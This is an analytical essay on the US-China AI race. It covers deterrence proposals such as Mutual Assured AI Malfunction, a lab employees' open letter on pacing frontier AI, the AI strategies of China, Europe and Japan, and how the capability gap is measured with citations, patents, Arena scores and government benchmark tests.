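*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to restrain the race that does not depend on trust. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the executive who had told Trump two months earlier to win the AI war.

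Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country aggressively tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, physically attack the data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to make such an attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and competing as usual in economic and military uses of AI.

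In the race model, MAIM removes the reward for finishing first. Cutting corners to win is pointless if the rival will wreck the project just before the end. MAIM could also restrain a government that cares nothing about safety, which an appeal to shared risk can't do.

But a threat of sabotage works only if each side can tell when the other has gone too far. That is harder to judge with AI than with a nuclear attack, because AI improves gradually, in data centers that also serve ordinary customers. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that one country's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. Anthropic thinks a longer American lead would give more time to work on safety, but Chinese officials could easily see it as the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to punish.

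A government whose data centre has been bombed might retaliate, and Katzke and Futerman count war between great powers among the main dangers of a race. MAIM is probably more convincing as a warning that nobody can safely seize superintelligence alone than as a stable way to manage the rivalry for years.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and several of Anthropic's co-founders. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

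Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They add that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

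The letter asks only for the ability to slow down, which let people with quite different opinions sign it. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Leo Gao thinks the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, says the letter understates the danger. He argues that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. Zvi replies that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

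The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure that the race model describes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarizes their position, which is that progress may soon require a slowdown but no lab can realistically slow down alone. The letter is weaker evidence about what most employees think. Zvi quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers were much better represented. Signing also had little consequence for the companies, because it committed none of them to slow down.

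### If the other side keeps racing

The obvious reply is that a race doesn't end because one side stops calling it a race. In the model, the follower decides whether to overtake based on the gap and how much it would dislike losing. If American officials changed their vocabulary but Chinese developers kept the same chips, talent and ambitions, the United States would have a smaller lead and would be describing its situation less accurately. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race* agrees that the dangers call for more human collaboration but denies that the West has "a responsible co-pilot" to work with.

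Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay give this reply some support. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate share the aim of containing China. A Chinese official who believes this wouldn't take an American slowdown as a sign of goodwill, at least while it came with tighter chip controls. The experts recommend more coordination among the major economies, though this is also the official Chinese position.

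The reply works well against people who say the race is a fiction or who expect kinder language to be enough, but less well against Katzke and Futerman or the letter's signatories, who accept that countries are under pressure and want an agreement for that reason. Bauschard also thinks the United States needs enough capability to deter aggression. Most serious critics of racing therefore want both countries to slow down together, and they need a way to check that both have.

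They may also need to offer China something. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without an outside enforcer because both sides are better off keeping it, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between them. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries similarly agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI version would require the United States to give useful technology to China while China was still its closest competitor, which is nearly the opposite of the chip and distillation controls that Amodei wants.

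## How Beijing, Brussels and Tokyo see the race

Whether China would accept such a bargain depends on what its leaders want from AI. Officials in China, Europe and Japan all talk about international competition, but most of their targets concern AI adoption and dependence on foreign AI, and few concern having the world's most capable model.

### China's plans

In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set out to make China the leader in AI. It called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set goals for three dates.

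| Year | Aim | Size of core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead overall, as the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan |

In its AI plan, the State Council acknowledged that Chinese researchers had produced few major original results in theory and core algorithms, and that the country lacked high-end chips and had far too few leading specialists. It hoped that AI would help with an ageing population and bring new economic growth. The plan also covers defence. The paragraph that recommends open-source sharing also calls for transferring technology in both directions between military and civilian users, which gives some support to American fears about a Chinese lead.

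By August 2025 the emphasis had moved towards using AI. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, the State Council tells ministries and local governments to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It argues that China has abundant data, a complete industrial system and many places to apply AI. A country with those advantages could gain a lot from models that are only nearly the best. The State Council still wants better models, and AI Plus supports very large computing clusters and new model designs, but the policy's headline targets all concern use and economic growth.

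### Open source and "AI for all"

President Xi (2026) put China's case to other countries in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He asked how the world could achieve "AI for all" when the divide between countries keeps widening, and called for open source, shared technology and a central role for the United Nations. He promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years. He also valued China's core "smart economy" industries at at least 1 trillion yuan. If he was counting the same industries as the 2017 plan, China has reached its 2030 target four years early.

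Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was presumably referring to US chip controls, though he didn't name the United States.

The speech came a day after China launched an institution to promote these ideas. Premier Li Qiang had announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, and eight more joined soon after, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Most of these countries are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and the founders include Russia, Brazil and Serbia.

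This offer is fairly attractive to a country with no frontier developer of its own. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes it as a bet that countries priced out of American models, and tired of following rules they didn't write, will prefer an organisation based in Shanghai. She also thinks the popularity of free Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. "AI for all" can serve that purpose even if Beijing means it sincerely.

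The offer depends on Chinese companies continuing to give their models away. Schaefer says they might stop because frontier models are increasingly expensive to train, so companies need more revenue, and because powerful open models are more dangerous to release. Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS adds that, according to media reports, Beijing may restrict foreign access to some open models. Such restrictions would closely resemble the American controls that Xi criticises.

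### Is Beijing trying to build human-level AI?

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that Beijing gives priority to long-term development goals and is not racing the United States to AGI, though many Americans assume it is.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, contains some evidence for both sides. It commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* identifies this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, although the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had urged attention to AGI in April 2023.

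China's 15th Five-Year Plan gives AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages, as the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out. Much of the rest repeats the AI Plus initiative. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, therefore concludes that Beijing is still concentrating on nearer-term uses of AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* reaches a similar conclusion.

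The case that Beijing is racing relies more on what the state and companies do together. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the same plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other advanced technologies. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that wide use of AI and the pursuit of AGI are parts of one strategy. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply breakthroughs on a large scale. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

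Wu's remark is good evidence about Alibaba but much weaker evidence about the government. Part of the disagreement comes from treating China as a single actor. Beijing's first priority is probably wide use of AI, while a few leading companies want AGI and get some state help. There is little sign of a national project that pools the country's chips and researchers. But Beijing could change course quickly. Trivium notes that AI agents had been popular for only a few months when planners wrote them into the Five-Year Plan.

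The companies' aims may matter more than Beijing's to the argument about slowing down, because a Chinese developer with paying customers will keep improving its models whether or not officials believe in AGI. The officials' beliefs would still affect a negotiation. If they mostly want better factories and services, they would give up little by accepting a joint limit on frontier models, but they would also see less need for one.

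### The containment objection

Beijing responded to Amodei's September essay within two days. The Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. A harsher editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The editorial's main evidence was that Amodei had called for both a slowdown and restrictions on China.

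The experts the Global Times quoted on the slowdown debate also doubted that American companies were sincere about slowing down. In the article, which Russian state media reprinted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought the talk of runaway AI was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage. State media chose these experts, and neither works on AI safety, so their remarks are better evidence of the official position than of what Chinese researchers think.

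Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, puts the objection more convincingly. She told the Associated Press that Beijing has an obvious question: if the United States wants China's help with frontier AI safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Chinese officials' suspicion also comes from years of experience. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai describes how American restrictions began with particular companies in Trump's first term and grew into a broader system under Biden, well before Amodei called for pacing. In November 2026, Xi called for more cooperation on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in the same week that Washington further tightened its chip rules and moved against Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, as The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international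 cooperation on AI* reports.

Critics who call Amodei's plan containment are right that it would hold China back. That doesn't show that the risks are invented, because a person can want to contain China and also be right that AI is dangerous. Ma's prediction was a little too cynical, since Anthropic has at least begun a short waiting period.

Beijing seems to object more to the proposed terms of a slowdown than to discussing one. Two weeks after criticising Amodei's essay, Guo called talks with the United States an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). A slowdown that applied equally to both countries, without new chip controls, would address most of Beijing's objection. Chinese officials might still refuse it because it would preserve the American lead.

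### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Some of China's best-known scientists worry about the same dangers as Amodei. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) treats a paper and lectures by the computer scientist Gao Wen as an early sign that influential Chinese researchers were thinking about catastrophic risk. In 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, co-wrote an article in *Science* with Western researchers. They warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI.

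It is less clear how much this has influenced the government. Chinese leaders have long wanted AI to be "controllable", but according to Carnegie they seemed to mean national security and sovereign control. In his July speech Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was his first known reference to that risk from AI specifically, but she doubts that it shows concern about alignment as Western safety researchers understand it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, suggests that safety seemed a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and that Beijing has taken it more seriously as they approach the frontier.

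If Lu is right, China becomes more interested in safety as the gap narrows, which weakens the case for making the gap as large as possible before negotiating. But her explanation also allows for a less encouraging motive. China may talk about safety because doing so helps it sell its models and promote its leadership abroad.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from Soares's institute, MIRI, collects statements like Xi's as evidence that China is willing to coordinate. MIRI campaigns for an international halt, so it has a reason to read them hopefully. China's institutions offer more modest evidence. In 2025 the country set up a network of existing AI institutes as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the network brought together well-connected experts to represent China abroad and advise the government,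 but did not appear set up to test frontier models independently.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the scientists' concerns broadly reasonable but sometimes vague, and warns that political conditions make their public opinions harder to interpret. A scientist may repeat an official line about safety without much conviction, or may be more worried than it is wise to admit.

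### Europe

European leaders worry that Europe will have to buy its AI from whoever wins. In his 2024 report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi argued that Europe had largely missed the first digital revolution and could miss the next one. American developers had built about 70% of the main foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt) since 2017. Three American companies held over 65% of Europe's cloud market, while the largest European provider had about 2%.

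Draghi blamed a divided market, a shortage of risk capital and too many overlapping rules. Almost 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. He thought it was too late to build rivals to the big American cloud companies. He recommended applying AI in industries where Europe is already strong, such as cars, robotics and medicines, and keeping enough European cloud capacity for sensitive data.

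Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI race is far from over". Two months later the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which covers computing infrastructure, data, skills, business use and simpler rules. The plan relies on a programme to raise €200 billion, of which €20 billion is for up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres that could train frontier models. Most of the €200 billion is supposed to come from private investors. Even the full amount would be much less than the $650 billion that Brookings reports four American companies have announced for AI in 2026 alone.

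Independence is the better argument for this spending. *Compute Forecast*, from Europe 2031, a project that imagines Europe's future with AI, puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at roughly 5%. It argues that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share. Europeans saw a small example of this risk in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. A European model could therefore be worth having even if it was a year behind the best American one, because its main purpose would be to keep working during a dispute.

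The French company Mistral is the obvious candidate to supply a European AI model. In September 2025 the chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in it and became its largest shareholder. This makes Europe less dependent on American models, but Mistral still trains on Nvidia's chips.

Brussels also presents its rules as a commercial advantage. In a 2020 white paper, the Commission argued that lack of trust was a main reason people and companies weren't using AI more widely. On this view, clear safety standards should increase use, and foreign developers are likely to adopt them too so they can sell to 450 million Europeans. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of EU standards abroad the "Brussels effect".

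The evidence that strict rules help Europe compete is weak so far. Only 13.5% of EU companies used AI in 2024, but this is hardly a fair test because the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, had barely begun to apply. European businesses have mostly complained about the rules. In July 2025, Mistral joined a group of large companies in asking for a two-year pause, and in September Draghi called for a pause in the Act's high-risk provisions. In November the Commission proposed delaying those provisions, which suggests that it had become less sure the rules were helping.

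The European Union is mainly trying to guard against dependence on foreign AI and to set the rules. It also wants to compete at the frontier, but its plans are small by American standards.

### Japan

Japan does less to present itself as racing. In December 2025, its cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan, which aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. In the plan, the cabinet first admits that Japan has fallen behind, even in everyday use. A government survey found that only 26.7% of people had used generative AI in the 2024 financial year. The cabinet wants to raise this to 50% and eventually 80%, and to attract about ¥1 trillion of private investment.

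Japan offers developers light regulation and unusually permissive copyright rules. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025, on which the plan is based, contains no fines. The government relies on guidance and existing laws, and can investigate harmful uses and advise companies. Japanese officials also argue that trustworthy AI can be a national strength. They therefore share some of Brussels' reasoning, but they ask much less of companies.

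The Japanese government's best case for catching up is in robots and industry. Japan's shrinking workforce, extensive manufacturing experience and detailed factory data could help it build AI that controls machines. This is close to China's argument for AI Plus. Japan can automate a warehouse without having the world's best chatbot, although better general models will probably make better robots too.

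For those general models, Japan relies heavily on American partners. Microsoft and Amazon have promised large investments in Japanese data centres, and OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in 2024. The Japanese investment company SoftBank has a joint venture with OpenAI to sell AI to Japanese businesses. It has also committed tens of billions of dollars to OpenAI, which helps fund the American lead.

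Japan's government supports domestic developers as a hedge. Since 2024 its GENIAC programme has helped pay for the computing power of companies such as Preferred Networks, which builds its own models, and Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up founded by former Google researchers. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a plan to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a large domestic model, involving SoftBank and Preferred Networks. That is roughly $6.4 billion, or about 1% of what the four American companies plan to spend in one year. It could pay for a useful model that handles Japanese well and keeps sensitive data at home, but is very unlikely to put Japan at the frontier.

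Some Japanese developers save money by building on Chinese open models. This weakens the claim to independence only partly, because a supplier can stop releasing new models but can't switch off weights that a company has already downloaded. Xi's open-source argument therefore has some appeal even in a close American ally.

Japan has also tried to influence the rules. When it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Voluntary rules suit a government that wants to attract foreign companies, but they give it little control over what those companies do elsewhere. An American slowdown would affect Japan through Japanese suppliers and SoftBank's investment in OpenAI, and Tokyo would probably have little say in when it began.

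## Papers, patents and models

Governments base AI policy partly on how far ahead or behind they believe they are, but the ranking depends on which of the usual statistics is used. China publishes the most AI research and gets by far the most AI patents, while the United States makes more of the leading models. Europe does surprisingly well on citations but very badly on models. Japan's best result is in patents.

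The figures below come from the full survey that Lynch summarizes, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

| Measure | China | United States | Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 11.1% | Not listed |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 19.5% | Not listed |
| Papers in the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 | No total | Not listed |
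| New AI patents, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | 3.0% | About 4% |
| Citations of AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | 2 | None listed |

The survey gives no separate publication share for Japan, which is included in the 17.1% for the rest of the world. Japan's 4% share of patents is a rough calculation from the survey's figure of 4.3 patents per 100,000 people.

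### Papers

The reported figure for China's share of publications is probably too low. Stanford HAI couldn't assign 39% of the 2024 publications to any country, because its database often lacks the authors' institutions. If those publications were split among countries in the same proportions as the rest, China's share would be about 29%, Europe's 18% and the United States' 12%. The unassigned share jumped in 2024, probably because of a change in the database's records, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. The reported American share fell by three percentage points that year, and missing data may explain some of the fall.

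The survey also covers only English-language publications, so it leaves out researchers who write in Chinese or Japanese and understates the amount of research done in China and Japan.

China's lead is much narrower in citations. On these figures, an American or European paper attracts about one and a half times as many citations as a Chinese one, assuming the missing records affect all regions equally. The United States still has more of the 100 most-cited papers than China, but its lead has shrunk. Its count fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41.

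The comparison of 46 to 41 is imprecise because both totals can include the same paper. A paper by researchers in Beijing and Boston, for example, is credited once to China and once to the United States. The ten places listed in the survey for 2024 share 155 credits for 100 papers, so a lot of this work is international. The survey also counts Hong Kong separately, which lowers China's total.

A larger problem is that the leading American companies have stopped publishing much of their best work. Companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024. Yet companies made 87 of the 95 notable models in the survey for 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most expensive models or how much data went into them. DeepSeek, by contrast, published its method for R1 in detail. Secrecy may therefore explain some of the American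 decline in top papers, although the survey doesn't break down the company papers by country.

### Patents

China had about 98,000 of the roughly 131,000 new AI patents in 2024, while the United States had about 15,900. But American patents have received more than half of all the citations that later patents make to AI inventions. Citations are a common but disputed measure of influence.

This comparison favors the United States because the citation figures go back to 2010. In 2015 the United States still had 42.8% of new AI patents, and those older patents have had much longer to attract citations. Comparing patents of the same age is fairer. After ten years, 19% of American AI patents have no citations, compared with 32% of Japanese, 35% of European and 44% of Chinese ones.

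Citations don't settle whose patents are better, because inventors mostly cite patents from their own country and citation habits differ. Stanford HAI also finds that American filings often cite Chinese patents, so Chinese inventions are evidently noticed abroad. Chinese filings cite American patents much less.

Japan's rate implies about 5,300 patents in 2024, more than Europe's 3,900. Europe's total may be too low, possibly because of how the survey treats patents from the European Patent Office, which it lists separately in another chart.

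The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives China 23.2% of publications and 69.7% of patents, but the survey itself gives 17.8% and 74.2%. The reporter probably took the first pair from the previous edition, which covered 2023. The article also says that China's notable models doubled from 15 and that America's increased, but the new edition reports that releases fell in every major region. The 15 seems to be the previous edition's count. The compilers keep adding older models to the list, so totals from different editions don't match. Missing records probably explain much of the drop in China's share of papers between the two editions.

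### Notable models

The count of notable models reflects frontier work more closely, but it still measures activity more than quality. The research group Epoch AI compiles the list by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or were historically significant. A specialised model can count for as much as the best general-purpose one. OpenAI alone had 19 entries in 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, so a few companies' release schedules strongly affect the national totals.

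The list also assigns a model to every country where one of its authors works, and its compilers may miss some Chinese models. These problems can't plausibly explain Europe's total of two, one from France and one from Britain. The count of 50 to 30 shows that the United States and China both have large industries at or near the frontier, but it doesn't measure the gap between their best models.

### What an Arena score means

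The claim that China has caught up is based largely on votes at Chatbot Arena. In March 2026 the best American model there, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Stanford HAI concluded from this 39-point (2.7%) lead that the gap "has effectively closed".

Arena scores work like Elo ratings in chess, in which only the difference between two scores has a meaning. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the chance that voters prefer the leader is

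1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model to the Chinese one about 56% of the time, ignoring ties.

The 2.7% has no such meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions the same but shrink the gap to 1.6%. It also makes no sense to compare the 2.7% with the gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points that The Next Web gives for 2023, which come from tests with right and wrong answers.

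A preference of 56% to 44% is small, but so are the differences among American companies. OpenAI's best model was 22 points behind Anthropic's, so voters would have preferred Anthropic's about 53% of the time. Most people's questions are easy enough for several models to answer well, and voters can't always tell which of two good answers is correct. Some companies may also have tuned models to do well on the Arena. Singh and colleagues, whose research the survey discusses, found that developers with more Arena data can improve their results on Arena-style tests.

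The Arena's past scores suggest a better way to read the gap, as months of progress. The best American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points is about five months, so the gap that Stanford called closed was probably not much smaller than the gaps that other researchers have measured in months.

Other percentages in the news have the same weakness. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3%. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores from another index, compiled by the company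 Artificial Analysis. The best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, which is 28% lower. The company had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models somewhat, and new American models had come out. But most of the difference between 3% and 28% probably comes from using different scales, so a series of such percentages can't show whether China is catching up.

### The gap in months

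Epoch AI avoids this problem by measuring the capability gap in months, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

The average is more reliable than any single comparison. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so that difference equals about seven and a half months of progress. But the plausible range for Qwen3-Max's score runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a span equal to almost a year of progress.

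Scores also jump when new models are released, so analysts have to choose how to measure the gap in months between American and Chinese models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to do this. Suppose the best American model scored 100 in January, its successor scored 120 in July, and a Chinese model scored 110 in October.

- Counting from the January model gives nine months, which is too long because the Chinese model is better than that one.
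- Counting from the July model gives three months, which is too short because the Chinese model is still worse.
- A straight line between the American scores reaches 110 in April, which gives six months.

The measured gap between open-weight and closed models can vary greatly with the method used. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, or eight points on its index. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out roughly eight months apart, differ by about eight points. At the frontier's usual pace, probably the fairest measure of the three, an eight-point gain would take seven months.

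### Government tests

The American government estimates a slightly larger gap than Epoch AI's average. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from which models solved which questions, using 16 tests and 35 models. It then draws trend lines through the scores of the best American and Chinese models.

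The scale works like Elo, with 400 points again multiplying the odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. These gaps are much bigger than those on the Arena because CAISI's tests include problems that are hard even for the best models.

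DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI got similar results on tests with public questions, but not on two tests whose questions it keeps private or that few outsiders have seen.

| Test | Public questions? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
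| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |

One explanation is that V4 Pro had seen some of the public questions in training, or that DeepSeek had concentrated on that kind of question. The other is that the public tests have become too easy to separate good models, since three models that all score above 90% could still be very different. Both explanations are probably partly true.

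CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, so readers may reasonably ask whether it wanted to find a large gap. As precautions, it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. Its conclusion has also been fairly steady. In November 2025 CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the most capable Chinese model so far but still found it behind the leading American ones.

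In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that open-weight models lagged the frontier on cyberattacks by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so this is also a comparison between China and the United States.

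In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer attacks against simulated company networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI is more confident in the short-task result because it has many more short tasks. But the longer attacks are closer to what a real attacker would do, and Chinese models seem weaker at keeping a plan going over many steps.

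Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K3, is a good example of how far impressions and tests can differ. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says that K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. A week after K3's release in July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) told a different story about hacking:

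| Test | Best American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of a program, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | Not given |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which is a real advance on GLM-5.2. The assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark. A model can also be excellent at web development without being good at hacking.

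The table brings together the estimates in months. They don't all compare the same models, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

| Estimate | Comparison | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–25 | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Calculation from Arena scores | Best Chinese and American models, March 2026 | About 5 |
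| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models on cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, late 2026 | 6–7 |

China probably gained some ground in the first half of 2026, at least in cyber skills. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the gap could now grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American models, but nobody has yet measured a gap that large at the end of 2026.

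The same methods give a rough estimate of Europe's position. On the Arena in March 2026, Mistral scored 1,416, only eight points behind DeepSeek and 87 behind Anthropic, the American leader. At 7.5 points a month, the gap with Anthropic was almost a year. The gap was similar on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, when Mistral Medium 3 was 12 points, or about ten months, behind OpenAI's best model. Europe makes very few leading models, but its best one is not hopelessly far behind. Neither set of figures includes a leading Japanese model.

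### Why release dates can understate the gap

Nearly all of these estimates are based on models' release dates. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in October, the releases are six months apart but the American company was nine months ahead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven, which puts the actual American lead at about nine months.

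The direction of this correction is surely right, because comparisons of publicly released models, such as CAISI's, leave out models like Claude Mythos Preview. Its size is much less certain, because two months is one writer's estimate and Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. In the other direction, UK AISI may have made the open models look slightly weaker than they are, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

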